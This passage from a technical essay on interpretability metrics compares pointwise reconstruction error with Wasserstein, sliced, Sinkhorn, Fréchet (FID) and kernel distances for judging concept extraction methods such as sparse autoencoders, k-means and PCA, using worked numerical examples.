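The averaged distance still captures more than the mean and variance of each coordinate. *Regularizing Activations in Neural Networks via Distribution Matching with the Wasserstein Metric* (Joo, Kang and Kim, 2020) plots four two-dimensional distributions with the same coordinate means and variances: a round normal cloud, a normal cloud with correlated coordinates, a skewed cloud and a cloud with two peaks. Coordinate-wise *W*₁ would separate the skewed and two-peaked clouds from the round one, but not the correlated cloud.

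The averaged distance also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes in the example by 45 degrees changes the activations to (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0), and the reconstructions to (0, √2) and (0, −√2). Each coordinate now has a *W*₁ of √2, so the averaged distance rises from 0 to 1.41, the most the bound above allows. The full distance is still 2, because rotating the axes does not change the distances between points.

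The dependence on direction grows with the dimension. In a layer with 2,048 coordinates, shifting every reconstruction by 1 along a single axis gives an averaged distance of 1/2,048, whereas a shift of the same length spread evenly over all the axes gives about 1/45. This is awkward for testing concepts, because a concept can point in any direction, and under superposition most features cannot each have a separate axis.

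### Random directions

The *sliced* Wasserstein distance replaces the coordinate axes with random directions. To compute it, draw a direction θ of length 1, project every activation and reconstruction onto it, and apply the sorting formula to the resulting numbers. The distance averages the results over all directions:

*SW*ₚᵖ = average over θ of *W*ₚ(θ·*a*, θ·*â*)ᵖ.

In the example with reversed signs, *W*₁ along a direction at angle φ to the first axis is 2 × min(|cos φ|, |sin φ|). This is zero only along the two coordinate axes, which are the only directions that the averaged version examines. The average over all angles is about 0.75. At order one, the sliced distance equals the expected value of the coordinate-wise average when the axes are rotated at random.

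A sliced distance of zero guarantees that the two distributions are equal. Nguyen's *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) proves this with the Fourier transform of a distribution, which for each vector ω is the average of e^(−*i* ω·*a*) over the activations *a*. Any ω is a length *t* times a direction θ, so this average depends only on the projections θ·*a*. If the projections of two distributions match in every direction, the distributions have the same Fourier transform, and they must be equal because different distributions have different transforms.

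The proof requires all directions, but a computer can try only a finite number *L*. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*L*, and the computation takes on the order of *L*(*dn* + *n* log *n*) steps. Joo and colleagues chose 256 directions when they used random projections to push a network's activations towards a normal distribution during training. With 256 directions, 16,000 activations of 2,048 numbers each require about 8 billion multiplications, which is little work for a modern graphics processor.

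High dimension causes another difficulty, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular concept. If every reconstruction in a layer with 2,048 coordinates moves by 1 in the same direction, the full *W*₁ is 1 but the sliced distance is only about 0.018.

A small sliced distance also implies little about the full one, so the guarantee for a sliced distance of exactly zero has little practical use when the distance is merely small. For distributions inside a ball, Nguyen gives an upper bound on the full *W*₁ that is proportional to the sliced distance raised to the power 1/(*d* + 1). With 2,048 coordinates, reducing the sliced distance from 1 to one millionth lowers this bound by less than 1%.

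### Sinkhorn approximation

Another option is to keep the full vectors and solve an easier transport problem. Peyré and Cuturi describe *entropic regularisation*, which minimises

Σ *P*ᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ − ε *H*(*P*), with *H*(*P*) = −Σ *P*ᵢⱼ (log *P*ᵢⱼ − 1),

where *C*ᵢⱼ is the cost of moving mass from *a*ᵢ to *b*ⱼ. The entropy *H* is larger when the mass is spread over more entries of the table, so the second term blurs the coupling. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this problem by starting from a table with entries e^(−*C*ᵢⱼ/ε) and rescaling its rows and columns in turn until they have the right sums. These steps are simple matrix operations that graphics processors perform quickly.

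The transport cost approaches that of exact transport as ε approaches zero. Increasing ε brings the solution closer to the independent coupling, which spreads each point's mass evenly over all destinations. Because of this blurring, even identical collections have a positive transport cost. For example, comparing the points 0 and 1 with themselves should give 0, but with plain distance as the cost, the blurred coupling has a transport cost of 0.018 at ε = 0.25 and 0.27 at ε = 1, approaching 0.5 for large ε. A common correction subtracts the cost of comparing each collection with itself.

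Blurring also makes the estimate less sensitive to which inputs were sampled. However, a Sinkhorn cost can't be interpreted unless the researcher reports ε, and a given ε blurs small activations more than large ones.

### The scale of the activations

Like the MSE, all these distances grow with the scale of the activations, so raw values are hard to compare between networks.

In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find concepts in six image networks, subtracted a concept's contribution from each activation, and measured *W*₁ between the edited and original activations. They also hid the corresponding part of the image, for instance with a black square or a blur. On collages of four small pictures, the distance for the ConvNeXt network was 0.46 after editing and 0.50–0.55 after hiding. For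 ResNet, it was 0.03 after editing and 0.04–0.06 after hiding.

In both networks, editing changed the distribution less than hiding did. But even the most disruptive way of hiding part of the image scored far lower on ResNet than the edit did on ConvNeXt. A difference in the size of the networks' activations could alone produce this gap, so the gap does not show that concept editing works better on ResNet.

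One remedy is to divide the score by that of a method that always returns the mean activation *m*, as the FVU does. For the full *W*₁, that method's score is the average of ‖*a* − *m*‖, and for *W*₂² it is the total variance. For the averaged version, researchers can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This prevents a few coordinates with massive activations from determining the average, but it also magnifies small errors in coordinates that hardly vary.

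### Fresh samples and a sample's own reconstructions

Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the distance between them, called the *sampling floor*, is not zero. The floor is low in one dimension, where the expected *W*₁ between two samples of 16,000 numbers each from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 is about 0.014. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the size of each sample.

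The floor falls far more slowly for full vectors. *Learning Probability Measures with respect to Optimal Transport Metrics* (Canas and Rosasco, 2012) proves that if a distribution is spread over *d* dimensions, its distance from any sample of *n* points shrinks no faster than *n*^(−1/*d*). This is because *n* points leave large gaps in a high-dimensional space, and the mass in those gaps has to be moved to the nearest point. Halving the floor takes about four times as much data in one dimension, but about a thousand times as much in ten.

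The relevant *d* may be smaller than the width of the layer if the activations lie near a lower-dimensional surface. But a rate estimated from a few small samples may not hold for larger ones. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the same distribution can converge at very different rates as *n* grows.

The sliced distance avoids this problem because every projection is one-dimensional. Nguyen's bound on its sampling error shrinks at the same rate in any dimension. At order one the rate is 1/√*n* if extreme activations are not too common. At order two the general bound weakens to *n*^(−1/4). *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that some smooth one-dimensional distributions reach 1/√*n* at higher orders too.

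The distance between activations and their own reconstructions is exactly 0 for a perfect method, whatever the sample size, because the method returns the same vectors. Anything unusual about the sample appears in both sets.

For several extraction methods, though, the full distance then adds no information to the pointwise error. Canas and Rosasco show that if a method replaces each activation with the nearest point of some fixed set, pairing each activation with its own reconstruction gives the smallest mean squared distance of any coupling, because no point in the set is closer. The set is the cluster centres for k-means, a flat subspace for PCA, and all non-negative mixtures of the concepts for CRAFT's non-negative least squares. In all three cases *W*₂² equals the MSE. An SAE's encoder does not generally find the nearest point, so its *W*₂² can be smaller than its MSE, though never larger.

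Reconstructions of a different sample belong to the same set, so they are at least as far from the original activations. A comparison with fresh data is therefore harder to pass, but in high dimension it can also rank methods wrongly. Suppose the activations have 2,048 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with standard deviation 1. In a fresh sample of 16,000, the nearest neighbour of a typical activation is about 60 units away, so the full *W*₁ between two real samples is at least about 60. The mean is only about 45 units from a typical activation, so a method that returned the mean for every input would get a lower distance than a fresh sample of real activations.

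Real activations are less uniformly spread than this, so the effect should be weaker, but the example shows why the distance between two real samples is not a reliable target for reconstructions. Researchers can instead test whether a dictionary generalises beyond the data used to fit it by encoding new inputs and comparing their activations with the reconstructions of those same activations, which avoids introducing a sampling floor.

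## The Fréchet distance and the score called FID

The full Wasserstein distance is slow to compute and needs very large samples, while the coordinate-wise version ignores how coordinates vary together. The Fréchet distance is a compromise that reduces each collection of activations to a mean and a table of variances and covariances, then compares these summaries with a formula. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard score for image generators, uses the same formula. Researchers who test concepts use the name FID for a score that is not computed with this formula.

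### The formula

Let μ₁ be the mean of the activations and Σ₁ their covariance matrix. The diagonal of Σ₁ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. Let μ₂ and Σ₂ be the same quantities for the reconstructions. The squared Fréchet distance is

FD² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the power 1/2 means a matrix that gives Σ₁Σ₂ when multiplied by itself.

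The formula comes from a transport problem. Pair every activation *a* with some reconstruction *b*, not necessarily its own. Expanding the square gives

average ‖*a* − *b*‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr Σ₁ + Tr Σ₂ − 2 Tr *K*,

where *K* is the covariance between the activations and their partners. Only *K* depends on the pairing, so the cheapest coupling is the one with the largest Tr *K*. The two covariance matrices limit Tr *K* to at most Tr (Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2), and if both distributions are normal (Gaussian), some coupling reaches this limit. FD is then exactly *W*₂. For single numbers with means *m*₁ and *m*₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the formula reduces to (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

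Other distributions may have no coupling that reaches the limit, so FD can be smaller than *W*₂ but never larger. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) credits this result to Gelbrich (1990). A large FD therefore proves that two distributions are far apart, but they can also be far apart when FD is small.

Suppose activations with two coordinates have mean (3, 1) and a covariance matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their reconstructions have mean (3, 2) and a covariance matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The product Σ₁Σ₂ has rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), so its square root has √3 in both diagonal positions and a trace of 3.46. Hence

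FD² = 1 + (4 + 4 − 2 × 3.46) = 1 + 1.07 = 2.07,

and FD is about 1.44. The 1 comes from the shift in the second coordinate's mean. The 1.07 comes entirely from the correlation: each coordinate has a variance of 2 in both collections, but the coordinates tend to rise together in the activations and to move in opposite directions in the reconstructions.

The averaged one-dimensional distance cannot detect this kind of change. In the earlier example with reversed signs, the averaged *W*₁ is 0, while FD and the full *W*₁ are both 2.

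For PCA, on the data used to fit it, the Fréchet distance adds no information beyond the pointwise error. The reconstructions keep all the variance along *k* directions and none along the others, so Tr Σ₂ and Tr (Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) both equal the retained variance. FD² therefore reduces to the lost variance (total minus retained), which is the MSE.

### From probability theory to image generators

In 1957 Maurice Fréchet studied a distance between two distributions of single numbers, which he defined using the joint distributions that have those two as their margins. Dowson and Landau extended the squared version to normal distributions of vectors in 1982 and obtained the formula above. Mathematicians also use "Fréchet distance" for a distance between two curves, which goes back to Fréchet's 1906 thesis. As Wu explains, FID takes its name from the work on probability.

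Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in 2017 to evaluate image generators. They passed real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and took the 2,048 numbers that one of its last layers produces for each image. FID is the squared Fréchet distance between the two resulting collections, so it corresponds to FD² rather than FD.

The earlier Inception Score is computed only from the generated images. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), Heusel and colleagues considered this its main drawback, and FID became known for agreeing with human judgement and for getting worse when noise damages the images. FID also takes little computation. It does not require paired images, which is essential for evaluating a generator because a generated image has no original to compare it with. A reconstructed activation does have an original, so concept extraction has less need for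 an unpaired score.

### Same mean and variance, different shape

Suppose a coordinate takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a method rebuilds them as −√10, 0, 0 and √10. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 5, so the Fréchet distance is 0 even though the reconstruction is wrong. The sorted values differ by 0.16, 1, 1 and 0.16, which gives a *W*₁ of about 0.58. The MSE, an ordinary pointwise error, also detects the loss. It is 0.51, or 10% of the variance.

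These reconstructions are a rescaled version of a standard least-squares result. A method that gives −1 and 1 the same code would rebuild the four values as −3, 0, 0 and 3, with an MSE of 0.50 and a variance of 4.5. FD² is then (√5 − √4.5)², or 0.013. Multiplying the reconstructions by about 1.05 restores the variance and reduces FD² to zero. The MSE rises slightly, and the method still cannot distinguish −1 from 1. A researcher choosing by Fréchet distance would prefer the rescaled version, although it contains no new information.

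K-means has a similar problem. The best two-point approximation to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 uses the points −0.80 and 0.80. The MSE and *W*₂² are both 0.36, but FD² is only 0.04, because the two points still have 80% of the original standard deviation.

Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that for every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. If the original is not normal, the normal distribution with that mean and covariance is one example.

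Chen also produced the effect in images by starting from random noise and adjusting 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The images still looked like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. The small sample inflates the score of the real photographs, but larger samples do not solve the problem. With 25,000 items in each collection, a two-peaked distribution built to match the mean and covariance of real features scored 2.00, and a second sample of real features scored 1.99.

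### Non-negative, sparse and heavy-tailed activations

A normal distribution is symmetric and has thin tails, but network activations often have neither property. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) notes that Inception's features are averages of ReLU outputs, and its histograms of features from Inception and three other image classifiers look clearly non-normal. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Jayasumana and colleagues that Inception features of standard datasets fail statistical tests of normality.

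The Fréchet formula still gives a valid lower bound on *W*₂ for such data, but the bound can be very loose when activations are sparse. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for 99% of inputs and 10 for the rest, so its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.99. A method that returned −0.895 for half the inputs and 1.095 for the other half would match this mean and variance and have a Fréchet distance of 0, although a layer that ends in a ReLU can never produce −0.895. Its *W*₁ would be 1.07, more than five times the *W*₁ of a method that always returns the mean.

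When a distribution has heavy tails, a few extreme values determine its variance. Suppose a coordinate takes the value 1,000 at one token in a thousand, as some massive activations do, and otherwise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that a method reproduces the extreme value perfectly but replaces every ordinary value with 0.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
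| MSE | 1.00 |
| *W*₁ | 0.80 |
| FD² | 0.00025 |

The method has lost all information on 99.9% of the tokens, but the standard deviation has fallen only from 31.62 to 31.61. If the ordinary variation lay in a separate, uncorrelated coordinate, FD² would include all of it, as it does for PCA. The distance is therefore least sensitive to losses in the same direction as the extreme values.

Heavy tails also make the covariance hard to estimate. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no extreme value, in which case the estimated variance is about 1 instead of 1,000.

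### Finite-sample bias

The Fréchet distance has a sampling floor too, even for normal data, because two samples from one distribution have slightly different means and covariances. FD² squares these differences, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

The floor comes mostly from error in the sample covariance. If *n* samples from a distribution whose *d* coordinates are independent and normal with standard deviation 1 are compared with the true mean and covariance, the error in the sample mean adds *d*/*n* to the score. The covariance matrix has *d*² entries, each with an average squared error of about 1/*n*, and together they add about *d*²/(4*n*). With 2,048 coordinates and 16,000 samples, the mean adds 0.13 and the covariance about 66. Comparing two such samples of 16,000 with each other roughly doubles the floor.

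*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for normal data, the worst-case bias of the usual estimate grows in proportion to *d*²/*n*. The random scatter around the biased value is much smaller, so repeated estimates can agree closely and all be too high.

The leading part of the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* in any dimension, so the floor still falls much faster than the full Wasserstein distance's floor. Chen's real features fit this pattern. The FID between two real samples fell from 24.3 with 2,000 items each to 1.99 with 25,000 each, so 12.5 times as much data reduced the floor by a factor of 12.2.

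One response is to use the same number of samples in every comparison, as *HistoFID* (2026) does for images of tissue. This removes one source of unfairness, but *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the bias also depends on the generator, so a generator can get a better score because its bias is smaller. One reason, from the formula for the mean, is that the error in a sample mean is proportional to the variance, so a more varied collection has a larger bias.

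The effect can reverse rankings at realistic sample sizes. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructed two distributions with 2,048 coordinates that FID, estimated from 50,000 samples, consistently ranked in the wrong order. The paper also proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

Chong and Forsyth correct for the bias by extrapolating. The main part of the bias is proportional to 1/*n*, so they compute FID at several sample sizes, plot it against 1/*n* and extend the line to 1/*n* = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample. A line through Chen's two values reaches 0.05 there, close to the correct value of 0.

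Chen, Li and colleagues extended the idea by cancelling the 1/*n*² term as well. On ImageNet, their second-order version with 10,000 images matched the accuracy of Chong and Forsyth's method with 50,000. They also introduced an estimator that calculates the correction terms from separate batches of data, and proved that its error, proportional to √(*d*/*n*), is the best possible up to a constant. The proofs assume normal data and a reference distribution whose mean and covariance are known exactly. All these corrections estimate the same formula more accurately, so none of them addresses its insensitivity to shape.

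As with the Wasserstein distance, the floor matters in concept extraction mainly when a researcher compares reconstructions with activations from different inputs.

### Kernel alternatives

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares distributions without summarising them by a mean and covariance. It uses a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), a function that measures how similar two vectors are:

MMD² = average *k*(*a*, *a*′) + average *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*).

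Here *a* and *a*′ are independent draws from the activations, and *b* and *b*′ from the reconstructions. If the two distributions are the same, the similarity within each collection equals the similarity between them, and MMD is 0.

*Demystifying MMD GANs* proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is MMD² on Inception features with the kernel (*x*·*y*/*d* + 1)³. Unlike FID, KID has a simple unbiased estimator. With a cubic kernel, MMD depends only on averages of products of up to three coordinates. Chen notes that KID is therefore also 0 when two distributions match on all of these averages.

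The values −3, −1, 1 and 3 and their reconstructions −√10, 0, 0 and √10 are such a case. Both sets are symmetric around 0, so the averages of their cubes are 0 too, and KID cannot distinguish them. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 41 for the original values and 50 for the reconstructions.

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/(2*s*²)), avoids this limitation because it gives a positive MMD for any two different distributions. Despite its name, it doesn't require the data to be normally distributed. The result depends heavily on the width *s*. For the same eight numbers, MMD² is 0.10 when *s* is 1 but about 0.0000001 when *s* is 10. A researcher using a wide kernel could not distinguish such a small value from sampling noise.

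*M3-Score* (2026) describes a popular version, CMMD, which applies a Gaussian kernel to features from CLIP instead of Inception. This change matters for judging pictures because CLIP learned from a much wider range of images and captions. Concept extraction doesn't involve this choice of features, since the activations to compare come from the network under study.

Kernel scores can also fail to detect the reduced spread typical of reconstructions. Chen drew samples of 100 vectors with 100 coordinates each and shrank the spread of one sample by 5% to 25%. A test based on KID detected the difference less than a quarter of the time. The Fréchet distance measures spread directly, but it also needed large samples. With 1,000 vectors, it detected a 5% shrinkage about three quarters of the time.

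Chen's proposal, ZID, combines six statistics, some based on Gaussian kernels of two widths and some on a graph that links similar items. To judge whether a score could be due to chance, it repeatedly shuffles the labels marking which collection each item came from. It also shows whether the second collection is too narrow or too spread out, which neither FID nor KID can do because both stay the same when the two collections are swapped. ZID detected a wide range of differences in Chen's experiments, including several that FID missed. The shuffling is designed for independent samples, so applying it to reconstructions would require separate inputs for the two collections.

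*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* instead keeps the Fréchet formula and divides the result among directions in activation space, with shares that add up to the total. This could help test concepts. In the earlier k-means example with four activations, FD² is 1 and lies entirely along the second coordinate, so the breakdown would show what the dictionary had lost. It would still miss any difference that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged.

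### What "FID" means in concept extraction

Fel and colleagues' FID differs from the score used to evaluate image generators. They define it as *W*₁ between the distribution of activations and the distribution of reconstructions, which involves no means or covariances and does not assume normality. They also took the activations from EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 rather than Inception. The objections to the Gaussian formula therefore do not apply to their score, and neither do results about how well the original FID agrees with human judgement.

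Interpreto, the library for explaining language models, credits Fel and colleagues in its FID class. The class's code, reproduced in Interpreto's *Concepts Reconstruction Metrics*, encodes the activations as concepts, decodes the concepts and applies a distance function named WASSERSTEIN_1D. The documentation gives the formula for the full *W*₁ but describes the calculation as one-dimensional, and it does not specify how the function combines coordinates. Averaging over them is the most likely reading, because Poché and colleagues take most of Interpreto's concept-learning methods from Overcomplete, the Kempner Institute's library, which averages.

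If a function instead put all the coordinates into one list, rebuilding (0, 5) as (5, 0) would score 0, whereas the coordinate-wise average would be 5.

Interpreto's pointwise score, the MSE class, also has a misleading name. Its documented formula sums the lengths of the errors without squaring or averaging them. In the k-means example, where four errors each have length 1, the formula gives 4, while the mean squared error is 1. Interpreto's *Concept Explanation Metrics* does warn users that the choice of distance strongly affects what a score measures.

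Overcomplete has separate functions for the two unpaired distances. The Kempner Institute's documentation lists *wasserstein_1d*, which computes the averaged *W*₁, and *frechet_distance*, which assumes normal activations. Fel also wrote Overcomplete, so the FID values in the 2023 paper may be averages over coordinates too, although the paper defines FID as the full distance.

| Name | Calculation | Differences that can leave it at 0 |
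|---|---|---|
| FID for generated images | FD² on Inception features | Anything beyond mean and covariance |
| KID | MMD² with a cubic kernel, on Inception features | Anything beyond averages of products of up to three coordinates |
| FID as Fel and colleagues define it | Full *W*₁ between activations and reconstructions | None between the distributions, but it ignores which reconstruction belongs to which activation |
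| FID class in Interpreto | One-dimensional *W*₁ | Relationships between coordinates, if it averages over them |
| *wasserstein_1d* in Overcomplete | *W*₁ per coordinate, averaged | Relationships between coordinates |
| *frechet_distance* in Overcomplete | Gaussian formula on any activations | Anything beyond mean and covariance |

A paper that reports "FID" for a set of concepts therefore needs to state the formula, including whether it uses the full vectors and whether it takes the final square root.

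Each of Overcomplete's two functions detects changes that the other misses. The Fréchet distance detects reversed correlations, and the averaged *W*₁ detects changes of shape within a coordinate. Even together, they miss some changes. For example, suppose eight inputs give the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each twice, so that exactly one coordinate is active at a time. A method reconstructs four of them as (0, 0) and the other four as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

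Each coordinate takes the values −1, 0 and 1 as often as before, and the means and covariances are unchanged, so both functions return 0. The cubic kernel also gives 0. The full *W*₁ is 1, because every activation is at least 1 unit from every reconstruction. A head that adds the absolute values of the two coordinates would output 1 for all eight activations, but 0 or 2 for the reconstructions.

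## Is matching the distribution a stronger test than small pointwise error?

One test can be stronger than another in three senses: passing it guarantees passing the other, it separates methods that the other scores as equal, or it catches failures that the other misses. Small pointwise error is the stronger test in the first sense, because it guarantees a distribution match and the reverse is not true. Whether a distribution distance separates more methods or catches more failures depends on the extraction method and the distance used.

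### Small errors guarantee a close match

Pairing every activation with its own reconstruction is one possible coupling. It may not be the cheapest, but the Wasserstein distance is the minimum over all couplings, so it cannot exceed the cost of this one:

*W*ₚ ≤ (average of ‖*a* − *â*‖ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

The right-hand side is the average length of the errors at order one and the root mean squared error (RMSE) at order two.

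The Fréchet distance cannot exceed *W*₂, as its derivation showed. That derivation relied on a limit on Tr *K*, where *K* is the covariance between the activations and their partners. For single numbers, *K* is at most σ₁σ₂, because no correlation exceeds 1. For vectors, *K* has the form Σ₁^(1/2) *C* Σ₂^(1/2), where *C* is a matrix that lengthens no vector, and the largest trace such a product can have is Tr (Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2). Every pairing therefore costs at least FD², a bound that Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023), in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors*, credit to Dowson and Landau. This includes the cheapest pairing, so

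FD ≤ *W*₂ ≤ RMSE.

The averaged one-dimensional distance obeys a similar rule. On each coordinate, matching every value with its own reconstructed value is one coupling of two lists of numbers, so that coordinate's *W*₁ is at most the average absolute error on it. Averaging over coordinates gives

averaged *W*₁ ≤ mean absolute coordinate error.

In the earlier example, where a coordinate had the values 7, 1, 4 and 2, the left side was 1 and the right side was 2.

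These inequalities hold only if both measures use the same order. In the earlier example where 1% of the activations had to move 10 units, the average error length was 0.1 but *W*₂ was 1. Both measures must also use the same reconstructions, because if the reconstructions come from different inputs, the activations can't be paired with their own reconstructions, and the sampling floor alone can exceed the pointwise error.

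The inequalities still hold if the researcher transforms the activations and reconstructions in the same way, for example by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation or removing a dominant principal component. A distribution distance therefore cannot show a larger loss than the pointwise error computed in the same units.

The inequalities are also useful in reverse: an FD of 3 proves that the RMSE is at least 3.

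### A perfect match with the wrong partners

Even a perfect match between distributions does not guarantee small pointwise error, as the earlier example of the swapped dog and van shows. Suppose a layer produces only two activations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often, and a decoder rebuilds each as the other. The original and reconstructed distributions are identical, so any distance between them is 0. But each error is (2, 2) or (−2, −2), with a squared length of 8. A method that always returned the mean, (0, 0), would extract nothing from the input, yet its squared error would be only 2, a quarter of the decoder's. Given the decoder's reconstructions, a head that adds the two coordinates would output −2 instead of 2, and 2 instead of −2.

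The swap is a rotation by 180 degrees, and other rotations can also preserve the distribution. Rotating a round normal distribution about its centre leaves it unchanged, so a decoder that rotated every activation by 90 degrees would match the distribution exactly while replacing each activation with a perpendicular one. Hamm and Korzeniowski note the general reason: by a theorem of Brenier, a rotation is never the optimal way to transport a distribution onto its rotated copy.

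A decoder can match the distribution without using the activation it is meant to reconstruct. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, point out that randomly chosen natural images match the distribution of natural images perfectly, although they are unrelated to the originals. Replacing each activation with one from a random other input gives an MSE of twice the total variance, or an FVU of 2. Similarly, according to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), language model activations generated from pure noise have much lower Fréchet distances than SAE reconstructions.

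Small pointwise error gives the stronger guarantee. It limits every distribution distance considered here, but the pointwise error can still be large when the distribution distance is zero.

### When both tests give the same number

Suppose the decoder halves the two activations instead of swapping them, returning (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Each squared error is 0.5. Exchanging the two reconstructions would raise each error to 4.5, so the original pairing has the smallest mean squared error and *W*₂² equals the MSE.

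The same is true for any dataset that a decoder shrinks or enlarges by a positive factor *c*. For any one-to-one pairing, write σ(*i*) for the index of the reconstruction assigned to activation *i*. Expanding the squares gives

Σ ‖*a*ᵢ − *â*_σ(*i*)‖² = Σ ‖*a*ᵢ‖² + Σ ‖*â*ᵢ‖² − 2 Σ *a*ᵢ·*â*_σ(*i*).

Only the last sum depends on the pairing. If *â* = *ca*, that sum equals *c* Σ *a*ᵢ·*a*_σ(*i*), which is largest when every activation is paired with its own reconstruction. Uniform shrinkage therefore raises *W*₂ and the RMSE by the same amount. Hamm and Korzeniowski give a formula for when each coordinate has its own factor. Their statement also allows negative factors, but the formula can fail for them. For example, multiplying the values 1 and −1 by −1 leaves the set unchanged, so the distance is 0, but the formula gives 2.

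A more important case of equality covers most of the older extraction methods. *W*₂² equals the MSE when a method replaces each activation with the nearest point of a fixed set *S*. Canas and Rosasco state more generally that *W*ₚ equals the pointwise error of order *p* for every *p* ≥ 1. The proof takes three steps.

1. All reconstructions lie in *S*, so any coupling moves each bit of mass from an activation *a* to some point of *S*. The distance is at least the distance from *a* to the nearest point of *S*.
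2. The average cost of any coupling is therefore at least the average of ‖*a* − *â*‖ᵖ, since *â* is that nearest point.
3. Pairing each activation with its own reconstruction costs exactly this much, so it is a cheapest coupling.

The first two steps apply to any distribution confined to *S*, not just the distribution of the method's own reconstructions. No distribution on *S* can therefore be closer to the activations than the one the method produces. This is Canas and Rosasco's second lemma.

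Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multilevel Clustering via Wasserstein Means* that minimising the k-means error is equivalent to finding the distribution on at most *k* points with the smallest *W*₂ distance from the data. K-means therefore optimises this distance without computing it. Fel and colleagues are right that k-means collapses the distribution to a limited set of points, but no other distribution on *k* points would be closer to the data in *W*₂.

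The result also applies to PCA, and to NMF when the codes are fitted optimally, as with CRAFT's non-negative least squares. If the solver stops early, the codes may be slightly wrong and the equality may not hold. Otherwise, the full distance gives no information beyond the pointwise error of the same order for any of these three methods.

Distances that take less compute, such as those measured on a single coordinate, can still be smaller than the pointwise error. Suppose k-means with two clusters replaces both (0, 0) and (4, 0) with (2, 0), and replaces both (1, 10) and (5, 10) with (3, 10). Every error has length 2, so the full *W*₁ and *W*₂ are also 2. But on the first coordinate, sorting both sets of values matches 0, 1, 4 and 5 with 2, 2, 3 and 3, which reduces the average difference from 2 to 1.5.

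| Example | RMSE | *W*₂ | FD | Mean absolute coordinate error | Averaged *W*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 2.83 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Halving | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| K-means | 2 | 2 | 1.99 | 1 | 0.75 |

The averaged distance in the last row is lower than the pointwise error because it discards information by re-pairing each coordinate's values without regard to the other coordinate.

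The nearest-point result also applies to finite samples, with the reconstructions themselves as the set *S*. If every activation in a sample is closer to its own reconstruction than to any other input's reconstruction, the full distance equals the pointwise error, whatever method produced the reconstructions. This condition is easy to meet in high dimension because different activations are usually far apart. A researcher can check it before running a transport calculation.

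### When a sparse autoencoder leaves a gap

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that common SAE encoders find a nearest point in the space of codes. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset, and moves the result to the nearest allowed code. A ReLU encoder allows codes with no negative entries, and a TopK encoder also limits them to at most *k* positive entries. SAEs therefore do not generally search for the reconstruction nearest to the activation, and the nearest allowed code need not produce it.

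A poor encoder does not by itself make *W*₂² smaller than the MSE. The SAE of Cunningham and colleagues, for example, uses the same directions to encode and decode. The code of a concept *v* is ReLU(*v*·*a* + *b*), so it never decreases as *v*·*a* grows. The best pairing σ is the one that maximizes Σ *a*ᵢ·*â*_σ(*i*). This sum splits into one sum per concept, in which each value of *v*·*a* is multiplied by the code paired with it. A sum of products is largest when both lists are in the same order, and the original pairing already puts them in that order for every concept. No other pairing has a smaller squared error, so *W*₂ equals the RMSE.

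Equality also holds for separate encoding and decoding directions if the codes are optimal. Suppose that each activation receives the code *u* that minimises ‖*a* − *Vu*‖² + *r*(*u*), where *r* is any penalty on codes, such as a multiple of their sum. Another activation's code was also available, so for every *i* and *j*

‖*a*ᵢ − *â*ᵢ‖² + *r*(*u*ᵢ) ≤ ‖*a*ᵢ − *â*ⱼ‖² + *r*(*u*ⱼ).

When these inequalities are added over any one-to-one re-pairing of activations with codes, the penalties cancel because each code appears once on each side. The sum shows that the re-pairing cannot reduce the total squared error. The same result holds under a limit on the number of active concepts, since every code that one activation uses is also allowed for the others.

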